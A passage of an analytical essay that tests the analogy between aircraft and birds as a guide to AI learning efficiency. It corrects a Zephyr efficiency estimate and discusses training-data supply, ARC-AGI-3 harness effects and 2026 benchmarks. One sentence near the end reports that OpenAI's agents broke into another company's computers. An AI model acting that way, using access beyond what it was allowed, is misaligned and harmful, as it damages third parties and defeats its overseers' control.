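Whether we should count the wind's energy depends on what we want to know. An albatross has to find its own food, and soaring lets it travel much further on each meal. But aircraft can use the wind too. A sailplane can ride rising air for hundreds of kilometres without burning fuel, and if we counted only its own energy, as AI Impacts did for the albatross, its score would be infinite. A fair comparison has to treat the wind the same way for birds and aircraft.

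### The claim that engineers beat evolution

In October 2022 AI Impacts added the Airbus Zephyr S, an uncrewed solar-powered aircraft, and reversed its conclusion about transport efficiency because of a mistaken figure. The page now says that "engineers beat evolution", because it gives the Zephyr a score of 111.7 kg·m/J, about fifty times the albatross's middle score. If that score were right, the premise about waste would be badly wrong, since engineers would have overtaken birds in efficiency as well as in speed.

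The calculation in AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Airbus Zephyr S* (2022) has three steps:

1. Battery energy: 24 kg × 435 Wh/kg = 10,440 Wh, or about 37,600 kJ
2. Distance per energy: 56,000,000 m ÷ 37,600 kJ ≈ 1,490 m/kJ
3. Transport efficiency: 1.49 m/J × 75 kg ≈ 111.7 kg·m/J

The second step is wrong because it combines the energy in one full battery with the distance covered in a flight of many weeks, during which solar cells recharged the battery every day. This is like working out a car's fuel economy by dividing a year's driving by one tank of petrol.

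MacKay applied the method to the Electra, a single-seat electric aeroplane that flew 50 kilometres on one charge in 2007. He estimated that the flight used 5.5 kilowatt-hours. With a take-off mass of 265 kilograms, that gives about 0.67 kg·m/J, close to the figure for a 747.

AI Impacts also misread how long the Zephyr flew. It gives 26 days, citing the U.S. Army's *APNT/Space CFT concludes high altitude experimentation* (2022), but that announcement says the flight lasted 64 days and the previous record was just under 26. *HAPS through the Lens of Satellites and UAVs* (2026), a survey of high-altitude aircraft, puts the flight at 64 days and 18 hours. The mistake did not affect the score, which doesn't depend on duration, but the correct figure helps show how implausible the score is. Over that time, a single battery charge would supply less than 7 watts, about enough for an LED bulb, to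 an aircraft that weighs as much as a person.

MacKay's formula gives another check. Multiplying 111.7 by g gives about 1,095, which should equal the lift-to-drag ratio times the propulsion efficiency. No propulsion system is more than 100% efficient, so the lift-to-drag ratio would have to be at least 1,095. At that ratio, the Zephyr could glide with its motors off from a height of 20 kilometres to the other side of the world. The best sailplanes have a ratio of about 70.

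The corrected estimate below is a new calculation, not a published figure. The quickest correction is to count 64 battery charges instead of one, which reduces 111.7 to about 1.7. This assumes exactly one full charge a day and uses distance over the ground, which was much less than the aircraft would cover through the air in that time at its normal speed.

A better method uses power and speed. Jackson, in *AALTO Zephyr 8*, reports a maximum mass of 75 kilograms and a cruising speed of 50 to 60 knots when there is no wind. Richard Tyler, vice-president of flight operations at AALTO, the company that now makes the Zephyr, told him that the motors produce just under a kilowatt at peak climb and normally half that at cruise. The Zephyr has two motors, and the article does not make clear whether these figures are for each motor or for both together. If we take 55 knots, or 28 metres per second,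 and treat the whole flight as level cruise, the two possibilities are:

500 watts in total: 75 kg × 28 m/s ÷ 500 W = 4.2 kg·m/J

500 watts per motor: 75 kg × 28 m/s ÷ 1,000 W = 2.1 kg·m/J

The second is more believable because, with a 70% efficient propeller, it requires a lift-to-drag ratio of about 29, while the first requires about 59, close to that of the best sailplanes. *General Design Considerations for Solar-Electric High-Altitude Long-Endurance Aircraft* (Bierig, Nikodem and Rothe, 2024) gives drag figures for an aircraft of this type that imply a ratio of about 27. With the paper's allowances for losses in the wiring, motor and propeller, such an aircraft would score about 1.6 kg·m/J. The Zephyr's real score is therefore probably about 2 kg·m/J, in the same range as the albatross's and about a fiftieth of AI Impacts' figure.

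Even 2 kg·m/J is too high for a fair comparison with the 747, because it counts energy only after the Zephyr's solar cells have turned sunlight into electricity. A jet engine loses about two thirds of its fuel's energy, and the 747's score includes that loss. The Zephyr's cells lose about 70% of the sunlight that reaches them. Including this loss lowers the Zephyr's score to about 0.6, the same as the 747's. The Zephyr also flies slowly and carries only four or five kilograms, so it does not surpass birds in the ways that made aircraft a tempting precedent.

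### Gliding birds and small drones

Comparing gliding birds with drones of similar size and speed is more informative than comparing an albatross with a jumbo jet. In *Aerodynamic efficiency of gliding birds vs comparable UAVs*, Harvey and Inman (2021) collected published lift-to-drag ratios for such birds and drones, leaving out drones with rotors or flapping wings. They had expected a clear difference, but found no definitive evidence that any gliding bird is more or less efficient than a comparable drone.

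It is hard to measure how well birds glide. To compare species, a researcher needs to know a bird's sinking speed to within about a centimetre per second, and an unnoticed updraught can spoil the result. Harvey and Inman consider measurements of live birds gliding in wind tunnels the most reliable. Swifts and jackdaws did best in these, with glide ratios of about 13, though wild birds may be capable of better glides.

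Most of the drones had ratios between 3 and 14, but one designed for monitoring volcanoes reached 18 and an unpowered glider reached 24. Among the larger and faster flyers, at least one drone did better than every bird tested in a wind tunnel under comparable conditions. But those tests did not include the albatross, which is probably among the best gliders.

Birds did better among the smallest and slowest flyers, but the review found a published ratio for only one drone in that group. CICADA, a cheap disposable glider, had a ratio of 3, much lower than those of swifts, jackdaws and laggar falcons. Its designers needed gliders that would stack neatly in a container, so its low ratio is weak evidence about what engineers could build if they were aiming for a high one.

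Harvey and Inman's review covered only steady gliding, not soaring, and did not compare muscles with motors. But lift-to-drag ratio is one of the two quantities in MacKay's formula, and the other is the efficiency of the muscle or engine, which is somewhat lower for muscles than for jet engines. Together, the review and the formula give little reason to think that birds would be much more efficient than well-designed aircraft in still air.

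### A small gap in flight and a very large one in learning

A 747 uses more energy than an albatross to move the same weight the same distance, but less than ten times as much, and the wind may account for all of the albatross's advantage. By this measure, modern airliners do not use far more energy than birds.

The premise that aircraft are wasteful is closer to the truth for early ones. The Wright Flyer's middle score is about a fiftieth of the albatross's, or about a twelfth of what an albatross might manage in still air. The Vickers Vimy, the type of bomber that made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic in 1919, scored about a thirteenth of the albatross's figure, but it was much faster and carried far more. Engineers therefore surpassed birds in speed and load before they matched them in efficiency, and the Vimy is a better example than the 747 for someone defending the efficiency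 claim.

Even so, the gap in learning is much larger. Qwen3's training text was about 360,000 times what a child hears, and Flapping Airplanes estimates that people are between 100,000 and 1,000,000 times more data-efficient than current models. A factor of 360,000 is 45,000 times the factor of 8 between the albatross and the 747. An aircraft 360,000 times less efficient than an albatross would run out of fuel after about 120 metres, even if fuel made up half its mass, so flight offers no example of a machine that succeeded despite being that inefficient.

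A defender could answer that the two gaps measure different things. Counting the words a learner reads ignores how much it ends up knowing, just as distance per unit of energy ignores how much a flyer carries. By distance per unit of energy, the 747 is over 100,000 times worse than the albatross, yet it is plainly a success. Once we account for weight, that gap shrinks to less than a factor of ten. The learning gap might also shrink if we accounted for the fact that Qwen3 has read about law, chemistry and programming in many languages.

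But Qwen3 would need 45,000 times the child's skill to shrink the gap in learning efficiency to a factor of 8, and nobody has a scale for measuring how many times more skilled one is than the other.

Defenders can also reply that the ratio doesn't matter as long as the machine is affordable. An airline deciding whether to buy a 747 considers whether passengers will pay for the fuel, not how the plane compares with an albatross. At 10.77 kilograms per kilometre, the fuel comes to about 27 grams for each of 400 passengers. Similarly, a developer that can pay for 36 trillion tokens and sell the model to millions of customers has little reason to care that a child needs far fewer words.

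This reply is largely right about what makes a machine worth building, but it weakens the argument from flight. If affordability is what matters, we need to know whether AI developers can obtain and pay for enough data. Comparing the energy use of aircraft and birds doesn't help us find out.

If aircraft were inefficient enough, some journeys would be impossible at any price, because an aircraft has to carry its fuel. Its range is proportional to its transport efficiency, so a 747 that was ten times less efficient would fly about 1,300 kilometres on a full load of fuel instead of 13,000, and could not cross the Atlantic non-stop. A language model does not have to carry its training text, so any limit on how inefficiently it can learn must come from something else, such as the supply of data.

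## Whether training data plays the part that fuel plays in flight

Early aircraft could waste energy because petrol was cheap and held a great deal of energy per kilogram. To get by with slow learning, AI developers need something equally plentiful, and in the argument from flight, that resource is training data. But data differs from fuel, and only some of the differences help the argument, while others weaken it.

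### Paying once or on every trip

An aircraft burns fuel every time it flies. A 747 carrying 400 passengers on a 5,500-kilometre Atlantic crossing burns about 150 kilograms per passenger. A developer pretrains a language model once, and everyone who uses it afterwards benefits from that training run.

Dividing a training run among its users shows how much difference this makes. OpenAI said in September 2026 that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to ПРАЙМ's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026), a Russian news report. OpenAI doesn't publish how much text it trains on, but *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives a figure of 33 trillion tokens for the larger of its two models. If ChatGPT's model read the same amount:

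33,000,000,000,000 tokens ÷ 1,200,000,000 users = 27,500 tokens per user

At three quarters of a word per token, that is about 20,600 words. A child who hears 100 million words in twelve years hears nearly 23,000 a day, so each user's share of the training text is less than a day of a child's listening. Even if OpenAI used ten times as much text as DeepSeek, the share would be about nine days of listening.

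Nobody can copy what one child has learned into another, so 1.2 billion children would have to hear 120 quadrillion words in total, nearly 5,000 times as many as the model read. Training one model to make a skill available to a billion people therefore takes much less experience than teaching the skill to all of them.

This is a good reason not to worry about the cost of the text, but it doesn't make the model a more efficient learner. The model would have learned just as much from each word if it had only one user. Computing is the closer counterpart of fuel, because the model has to calculate each answer afresh and so that expense recurs with every use. Pretraining is more like designing an aircraft, which also has a one-time cost that the manufacturer recovers over many thousands of flights.

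If pretraining corresponds to designing an aircraft, the history of flight gives less support to the claim that AI can surpass people without learning as efficiently. The argument relies on early aircraft wasting energy in the air, but their designers were not especially wasteful. The Wrights measured about two hundred model wings, whereas natural selection worked on birds for more than a hundred million years. A defender who treats pretraining as part of design has a good argument that developers can afford it, but cannot cite the aeroplane as a machine that succeeded despite the same kind of waste.

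### When the cost comes back

The calculation per user assumes that one training run is enough for everything people want the model to do, but developers add further training for particular kinds of work. DeepSeek, for example, trained a specialist model for each target field, such as mathematics or coding. Each specialist learned from examples in its field and then by reinforcement learning. DeepSeek then trained a single model to imitate them all.

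*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, states that today's reasoning models can automate a field if their training covered it well and a program can check exactly whether an answer is right. Collecting the knowledge and building the checking programs are expensive, so the foundation expects companies to begin with fields where they can recover the cost.

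The cost of training a model is easy to spread when millions of people want the same skill. But suppose it costs a million dollars to teach a model one hospital's billing procedure, which only twenty clerks use. That is $50,000 per clerk, and the hospital has to pay again whenever the procedure changes. A new clerk might learn the procedure in two weeks. For work like this, a model that needs retraining is like an aircraft that needs fuel for every trip, and its inefficiency matters each time it is retrained.

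The paper contrasts these models with people, whose reasoning ability it describes as "*not* bound by domain knowledge". That is too strong, since a good surgeon may reason badly about tax law. But the surgeon could start learning tax law from a textbook, without anyone having to build a scoring program first. The important question is how often a model can also pick up a new task from instructions or a little practice, because then it doesn't need retraining.

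### The supply of text

In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, compared training data to fossil fuel. In June of that year Tamay Besiroglu, of the research group Epoch AI, had already likened developers' use of human writing to a "literal gold rush" that depletes a natural resource, according to PBS's *AI 'gold rush' for chatbot training data* (2024).

Besiroglu was describing his group's own estimate. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* estimates that there are about 300 trillion tokens of usable public human writing, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion. It gives an 80% chance that a single training run will use the equivalent of this whole stock between 2026 and 2032.

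The longer paper behind the estimate, by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, which they updated in 2024, shows how they reached it. They started from the number of web pages in Google's index and the average amount of plain text on a page:

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

Allowing for the uncertainty in each number raised their middle estimate to 510 trillion. They then lowered the estimate because only 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text seems good enough to train on. They also raised it because a model can train on the same text several times, which they think can make the text as useful as up to five times as much.

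An estimate made this way can change a lot, as estimates of oil reserves do. In 2022 the group thought there were about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text and expected developers to use them up by 2024. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could be better training material than books and scientific papers, and the estimate rose. DeepSeek has since trained a model on more than three times as many tokens as the 2022 estimate.

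DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens are about a ninth of the current estimate of 300 trillion. Training sets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year, and at that rate they would grow from 33 trillion tokens to 300 trillion in two and a half years. But Alibaba's Qwen3, from 2025, had already used 36 trillion. Two companies' models are a small sample, and others may be using far more, but DeepSeek at least produced a much stronger model in 2026 without using more text than Alibaba had the year before.

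Text also doesn't run out the way oil does. Burning a litre of kerosene destroys it, but a developer can use the same web page to train every model it builds. The stock of text does limit how much new material any one model can train on, and repeating the same text soon brings diminishing returns. Sutskever's comparison correctly implies that people write new text too slowly to sustain the past growth of training runs, but developers will still have the text that already exists.

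Developers could find more text, but most ways of doing so are unattractive. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing eight hours a day could write 70 trillion words in a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Social media and private messages hold perhaps two quadrillion more tokens, but using them would seriously violate people's privacy. Even that much text would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half, because demand was growing so fast. Developers could also keep making the network larger without adding text. Epoch AI estimates that this would bring gains equivalent to at most a hundredfold increase in computing power before progress levelled off.

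Developers can also try to make models learn more from less text, or have models write text to train on. The successful BabyLM entries show that good design can replace a great deal of text, at least for the skills that competition tests. OpenAI's models were reportedly writing about 100 billion words a day in 2024, but training repeatedly on a model's own output can make later output more uniform and less realistic. Training on generated material works much better where a program can check it. The winners of the 2025 ARC Prize competition generated extra puzzles to train a fairly small model and solved 24% of the test. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a loop in which a model invents puzzles, solves them, checks the solutions and trains on the successful reasoning, perhaps millions of times. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that leading models had absorbed its two earlier tests in a similar way, whether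 or not their developers intended it.

Whether training data runs out therefore depends on the task. An aircraft can use the same kerosene on any route, but a trillion words about cooking won't teach a model to run a hospital. Data for mathematics and programming may never run short, because computers can generate problems and check the answers. The argument from scarce data applies to tasks where nobody can check an answer quickly and few people have written about the subject, because a developer may run short of data long before reaching 300 trillion tokens.

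### How slow training can produce a quick learner

In-context learning lets a model learn a new task from its input while its connections stay fixed. Suppose a user explains that "ralo 3" means 7 and "ralo 5" means 11, then asks what "ralo 10" means. A capable model will probably infer that "ralo" means doubling a number and adding one, and answer 21. The two examples affect the answer because the model calculates it from everything in its input.

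Training a model to predict text gives it this ability because much writing is predictable only to a reader who learns along the way. A mathematics paper may define a symbol on its first page and use it on its tenth, and a novel has characters who appear nowhere else. A network that learns such things quickly will predict the rest of the document better, so training favours quick learning within a document even though the training itself is very slow.

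We therefore need to measure learning efficiency separately in pretraining and in the finished model. Qwen3's training text is 360,000 times as large as a child's, but that ratio doesn't measure how many examples Qwen3 needs to learn a new task once it is trained. Evolution is a precedent for a difference between the two efficiencies, because it was extremely slow and produced children, who learn quickly.

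A weakness of in-context learning is that the model retains nothing once the material leaves its input. DeepSeek's latest models accept up to a million tokens at a time, which is about as much language as a child hears in a month. That is enough for a long manual and a good deal of practice, but not for the experience a person gains over a career.

### Games without instructions

The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 tests how quickly a trained system can learn something unfamiliar. It consists of 135 small games that the ARC Prize Foundation designed. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal. The games contain no words or numbers, and the designers tried to make each one unlike the others and unlike existing video games. Most of the games are private so that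 developers can't train on them.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept the game only if at least two of them completed every level. So when the foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, it means that every game can be solved by at least some people. A typical attempt lasted between seven and eight minutes.

The score depends on how many moves a system makes compared with a person who is also seeing the game for the first time:

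score for a level = (person's moves ÷ system's moves)²

The human figure is roughly the median number of moves among people who completed the level. A system that needs twice as many moves gets 25%, and one that needs five times as many gets 4%, at which point the foundation stops the attempt. A system that beats the human figure earns a small bonus, but its score for a whole game can't exceed 100%. Later levels count for more than early ones. As *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, only moves affect the score, so a system can compute for any length of time between them.

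When the benchmark came out in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the leading models, with a score of 0.50% in the April revision of the foundation's paper. The original version compared models with the second-best of ten people, and by that stricter standard Opus 4.6 scored 0.25%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

Opus 4.6 scored 0.50% because it mostly failed to work out the games at all, not because it solved them very slowly. The foundation stops an attempt at five times the human number of moves, so every level that a model completes earns at least 4%. To score only 0.50% in total, Opus 4.6 must have completed no more than an eighth of the levels, counting later ones more heavily.

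Scores rose quickly after that. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 reached 1.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol then reached 7.8%. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the same standard conditions and 99.9% under more favourable ones, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

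The difference between Astra's two scores comes from the harness, the software that shows a game to the model and passes back its moves. ARC Prize's standard harness, which it uses for comparisons between companies, lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it grows long. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two models had used different harnesses.

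Keeping the earlier reasoning makes a large difference. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the official conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's overall score rose from 7.8% to 38.3% with those settings. Chollet responded that general settings available to every customer are fair, while software built specially for the benchmark is not.

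The Provider Adapter seems to me the fairer way to compare learning efficiency. The people who played the games could remember what they had been thinking a move earlier. A model that loses its reasoning after every move has to recover it from its notes, so a low score may reflect poor notes more than slow learning. The same models also learned far better when they could remember more, as one would expect if they were learning from their input.

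### What the number of moves measures

With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels and averaged 51.7% fewer moves per level. The ARC Prize Foundation had expected that even an AI that solved the games would have to explore much more than a person. It now says that leading models tend either to miss how a game works or, once they understand it, to play about as efficiently as people.

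*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on the previous year's competition, equates efficiency in moves with efficiency in learning. The two are closely related, but players also use moves to carry out a plan after they have learned the rules. Suppose a person takes 20 moves to learn how a level works and 40 more to complete it. If a machine also takes 20 moves to learn but completes the level in 10 more, it uses half as many moves in total without having learned any faster. Astra may well have gained some of its advantage this way, since it kept precise notes on positions and planned long sequences of moves.

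But better planning can't be the whole explanation, because a player has to discover the rules before planning. Astra used fewer moves than a person on nearly every level, which it could hardly have done if it had needed several times as much exploration. This is good evidence that a model can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game from about as little experience as a person needs, although it first needed far more text than any person does to gain that ability.

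It is harder to know how unfamiliar the games were. The format was public before developers trained the latest models, so they could have generated thousands of similar games for practice. The Decoder made this point about Opus 5 and cited results from Witness, a private collection of puzzle games that Guanghan Ning uses to test models. Opus 5 improved much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common rules, it stated the hidden rules before making a move, but when a game combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than the older Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same kind, although his tests can't show what training data Anthropic used. If Astra had similar practice, some of what looks like quick learning was knowledge it already had, and it would count as less intelligent under Chollet's definition.

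The games are also easier to learn from than most work. They have fixed rules and a definite goal, they respond at once to every move, and the player can restart a level. ARC Prize says that they don't represent the complexity of the real world and that Astra's result is not proof of artificial general intelligence. A manager who launches one product a month gets far less information from each attempt, and some of it is misleading. Quick learning in these games should make us less confident that a model would need thousands of launches to become good at the job, but we can't infer from it how many the model would need.

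Astra's quick learning was expensive. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. The foundation paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. The comparison is rough, because it sets the price of computing against the price of people's time, but it shows that a model can learn from little experience and still use a lot of computing. Prices may fall quickly, as they have for earlier models.

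A model that learns in context also has to learn the same things repeatedly. If a thousand companies each teach the same model the same procedure, it learns the procedure a thousand times and is no better at it for the next company. Each company can save its notes, but the model has to read them again each time. To make the skill permanent for everyone, the developer has to put it into the model's connections, which at present usually means further training, with much more data than the model needed to learn the procedure in context.

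## Whether machines win only on narrow tasks in prepared surroundings

People designed the ARC-AGI-3 games with fixed rules and a definite goal. Airliners also perform best in places that people designed for them, and one objection to the flight analogy is that airliners owe much of their success to those places.

A fully loaded Boeing 747 needs a paved runway about three kilometres long, as well as fuel lorries, mechanics and air traffic controllers. A sparrow needs none of these, and unlike a 747 it can perch on a branch, find its own food, heal an injured wing and reproduce. The objection is that aircraft beat birds only at a few things that engineers chose to measure, and only where people have prepared the surroundings. If AI surpasses people in the same way, it will do so only at a few measurable tasks in surroundings arranged for it, which is much less than the argument from flight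 seems to imply.

The objection combines narrowness with dependence, but either can occur without the other. A mosquito looks after itself with few skills, while a surgeon who has many still can't operate without instruments, electricity and nurses.

Whether aircraft seem narrow depends partly on who picks the measures. An admirer of birds could pick self-repair and landing in a confined space, and birds would win easily. A defender of the analogy can answer that people picked speed and load because armies, post offices and passengers would pay for them, not to make aircraft look good, and that there has never been much of a market for aircraft that reproduce. This supports the claim that aircraft are useful, but it doesn't show that a 747 is a better all-round flyer than a sparrow.

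### Building the surroundings around the machine

The philosopher Luciano Floridi calls this kind of preparation "enveloping". In robotics, an envelope is the three-dimensional space a robot can reach. In *Children of the Fourth Revolution*, Floridi (2011) extended the idea to any surroundings that people adapt to suit a machine's limited abilities.

Floridi's standard example is the dishwasher. Its designers built a watertight box with racks that hold the plates in position and put a very simple machine inside it, rather than building a robot to scrub dishes at a sink. *Quantifying Natural and Artificial Intelligence in Robots and Natural Systems* (2014) gives a rotating stick as an example of how simple that machine can be. Floridi later wrote that a dishwasher may clean dishes as well as he does, or better, without cleaning them the way he does or needing any intelligence. This is the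 same claim about mechanism that the flight analogy makes. But Floridi's example also shows how much the machine depends on the box, without which the rotating arm would spray water around the kitchen instead of cleaning the dishes. The flight analogy usually leaves out this dependence on prepared surroundings.

Enveloping was once confined to the inside of appliances and factories, but Floridi thought it had since spread almost everywhere. He argued that drones and driverless cars were improving because their surroundings suited them better, not because they had become intelligent. He did not think adapting the surroundings was foolish, since "it is a sign of intelligence to make stupidity work for you". But he warned that people may end up adjusting to the machines because nothing else works. For example, a household makes a small adjustment when it stops buying wooden-handled knives because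 the dishwasher ruins them.

An airport is an envelope in Floridi's sense, but aviation began without airports. In 1903 the Wrights took off from a wooden rail laid on the sand, and for years afterwards pilots used grass fields. Cities built long concrete runways once aircraft were useful enough to justify the expense, much as people improved roads for wheeled traffic. A lack of prepared surroundings is therefore a poor reason to expect a machine to fail, because people may build them later.

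For AI, the most important counterpart of the runway is probably the task whose answer a program can check. Software interfaces also help, because they let a model send an email or search a database by writing a line of text, so it doesn't need hands. Digitised workplaces help because a model can read invoices and messages stored as files, but not an agreement that exists only in a filing cabinet or in the manager's memory.

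Companies put their records on computers for their employees' convenience, long before language models could use those records. AI developers therefore have a very large prepared environment that they didn't have to build or pay for.

That inheritance also makes Floridi's account fit today's systems less well than it fitted those of 2011. Engineers had to build a box for the dishwasher's arm to work in, but a computer-use agent, a model that reads the screen and operates the mouse and keyboard, can work in software designed for people. Enveloping explains less of a machine's success as the machine becomes able to handle more ordinary human surroundings that nobody has altered for it.

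### Two satires about birds

Satirists have imagined birds making a similar objection to artificial flight. Dresden Codak's *Artificial Flight and Other Myths*, published on a webcomic's site, is a mock essay by the fictional Roger Puffin, Professor of Sleeping with One Leg Up at the Massachusetts Institute of Flying. Puffin defines true flight as powered, feathered and flapping, which rules out bats and insects. Researchers in his world hope to achieve "Strong A.F.", an artificial flyer that passes the Tern Test by convincing an average bird that it is a bird. Puffin suspects that even a working, flapping wing might be only a hollow doll without the essence of flight.

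No machine could prove Puffin wrong, because his definition excludes anything that isn't very like a bird. French's Seagull Test has the same fault, but the islanders who judge it are neutral, whereas Puffin has something to lose. He complains that weaker fliers have already lost their jobs to gliders, and asks why anyone would spend millions on an artificial flier when so many birds are out of work.

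In *Planes are still decades away from displacing most bird jobs* (2022), Guzey similarly satirized the complaint that machines are too narrow. He calls birds the only "general flight" machines and all aircraft "incredibly specialized". He argues that no plane has ever caught a goat and thrown it off a cliff, as an eagle can, and that none can match a cuckoo chick at pushing rivals' eggs out of the nest or a hummingbird at holding steady in violent air. Planes also need refuelling. He therefore expects pigeons and hawks to keep their jobs for decades, and says that if planes do improve, birds can retrain to supervise them. He concludes that he doesn't see how such machines could fundamentally change war, business or travel.

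GPT-3, an early language model, wrote parts of the essay, and Guzey warns that it might contain false claims. It states, for instance, that birds use orders of magnitude less energy than planes to lift the same mass, but the albatross's advantage over the 747 is less than a factor of ten. The joke still works because planes really can't do what an eagle does to a goat, and they changed war and trade anyway. Bombing a city or delivering freight overnight requires speed, range and load, but none of the other accomplishments on Guzey's list for birds.

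Real pigeons did lose their work as messengers, but mostly to the telegraph and radio, which makes the joke stronger in one way. In 1850 Paul Julius Reuter, who later founded the news agency, used pigeons to carry news between Brussels and Aachen because the telegraph line had a gap there. Once the gap closed, the telegraph replaced his pigeons, though it couldn't fly at all. His customers were paying for the news, not for how it arrived, and an employer who pays for a translation may care just as little about how the translator works.

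### What carries over to general intelligence

Aircraft have had large effects even though they can't do everything birds can. They are a counterexample to the rule that a machine must match a natural system's full range of abilities before it can matter much. Anyone who argues that AI won't matter much until it can do everything people do is relying on something like that rule.

Aircraft, however, have remained specialised. After more than a century, helicopters hover, jets fly fast and sailplanes soar, but no single aircraft does everything a bird does. If flight is a good guide, we should expect a collection of powerful specialised machines. The precedent is therefore weak evidence against the prediction that one system will exceed people at nearly all intellectual work. It is weak because aeronautical engineers weren't trying to reach bird-level flight, as Zador and colleagues observed,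 whereas many AI companies are trying to build a general system.

Work also differs from transport in how its parts fit together. An airliner does one valuable thing, and people do the rest, such as loading the bags and clearing the snow. If AI could do nine tenths of a job almost instantly but a person still had to do the last tenth, that person could finish ten times as many jobs. That increase would transform most industries, but it could go no higher, however good the AI became at its share. The objection about narrowness is therefore weak against the claim that AI will change the economy, but much stronger against the claim that AI research will soon run without people, because the remaining tenth would limit how fast the research could go.

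Machines can also do harm without learning as people do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's computers the month before.

### How far the benchmarks of 2026 reach

Mathematics shows some of what AI can achieve when a program can check the answers. FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's collection of research-level problems, and few mathematicians could solve many of them outside their own specialities. The best model scored about 5% when the set appeared in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). This is extraordinary progress, but the task was almost entirely prepared in advance. Somebody had already chosen each problem,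 made sure that it had a definite answer and stored the answer where a program could find it. The benchmark therefore doesn't test the ability to decide which problems deserve the effort, which takes up much of mathematicians' time.

METR's time horizons cover a wider range of work, mostly in software. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says that on METR's original graph the horizon of the leading models doubled every four months.

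According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind its original time-horizon calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. By May METR considered any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

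Performance inside AI companies looks much less impressive. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam used data that Google and OpenAI had released about their staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the models managed tasks of about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates that extend METR's results to the newest models gave task lengths 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

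Part of that gap comes from how METR measures task length. It times generally skilled programmers, and Naam notes that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. If we divide by ten, the models still do three or four times worse at work than the benchmark suggests. Some of the remaining gap may be error, since nobody measured the newest models' horizons directly. But enveloping would also produce such a gap, because someone has to write clear instructions and an automatic check for every benchmark task, and nobody does that for most office work.

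The same doubt applies to evidence that progress is speeding up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes a METR study of Anthropic's internal data, which found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though with great uncertainty. It also warned that the index behind the figure measures tasks that are easy to check and might exaggerate the real improvement.

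### Finished jobs and partial credit

*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab, 2026) is closer to ordinary office work. It consists of 108 jobs on a computer desktop, and the median job takes a person about 1.6 hours. In one job, the agent has to file an expense claim. It must follow a written guide, find the right amount among messy receipts and recover the employee's details from an old report. While it is working, an email arrives that changes the claim. The agent also has to notice an inconsistency that only the user can resolve, and ask the user about it.

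Researchers score each job against about 27 checkpoints and report two results. Epoch AI defines full completion as the percentage of jobs in which the agent passes every checkpoint. The partial score is the average fraction of checkpoints the agent passes, so an agent could score 90% without completing any job.

The benchmark's developers tested Claude Opus 4.8 in June. In late November, the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page listed two runs of that model's successor, Opus 5, at the same effort setting. OpenAI reported a score for GPT-6 Astra only on the 82 jobs that don't need the internet.

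| Model and run | Jobs completed in full | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lower run | 31.43% | 68.31% |
| Claude Opus 5, higher run | 44.33% | 77.67% |
| GPT-6 Astra, 82 offline jobs | none given | 72.6% |

These rows support only a rough comparison. Steel.dev, which tracks the published results, cautions that the benchmark's June and August releases differ in tasks and grading, which might explain why one model has two such different scores. Even the lower score shows a clear improvement within months, but the model still left more than half the jobs unfinished in its higher-scoring run.

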